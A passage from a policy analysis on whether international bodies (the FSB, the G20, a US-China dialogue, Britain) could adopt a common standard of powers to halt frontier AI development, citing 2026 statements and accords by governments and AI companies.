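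The FSB is unlikely to write an AI halt standard itself. Its Charter limits it to financial stability, and in a press release it promised only to consider steps "within its mandate and expertise" (FSB, 2026). Its AI work covers how banks, insurers and other financial firms use the technology. In its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB describes 12 practices as a menu and says they are "not intended to establish an international standard". In the final version of 15 October, it asked for closer human oversight of AI agents in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

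The G20 would be the natural place to endorse a halt standard, but the United States held its presidency in 2026. Jones (2025), writing before the presidency began, described the American government as keen on easing regulation. Bessent said the United States had brought private companies into a G20 session on AI, where executives explained how they used AI in supply chains and customer services. The G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

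President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary and gives nobody the power to order a halt, though the auditors could produce evidence that a halt authority would need.

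Relations with China were slightly more promising. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Like the contact lists of a bank's crisis management group, the channel could be used to give the first warning in a joint halt, but it creates no duty to act on that warning.

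Some developers have asked for more restraint than their governments have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. According to ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A few days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

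These statements make a halt law easier to propose, since two of the companies it would probably cover could not easily oppose every form of outside control. They are weaker evidence that the companies would accept an order to halt. An embedded evaluator resembles the official a halt authority would place inside a developer, but works there by agreement and can't overrule the developer's instructions. Leading companies may also favour a slower pace because it would keep rivals behind them.

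Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, while the governor of its central bank chairs the FSB. Britain also has the broadest emergency powers of the governments compared earlier and an institute that tests frontier models. It could therefore conceivably propose a common minimum of halt powers. But ministers have rejected this kind of shutdown power in Parliament, and they would first have to explain why they were recommending it to other countries.
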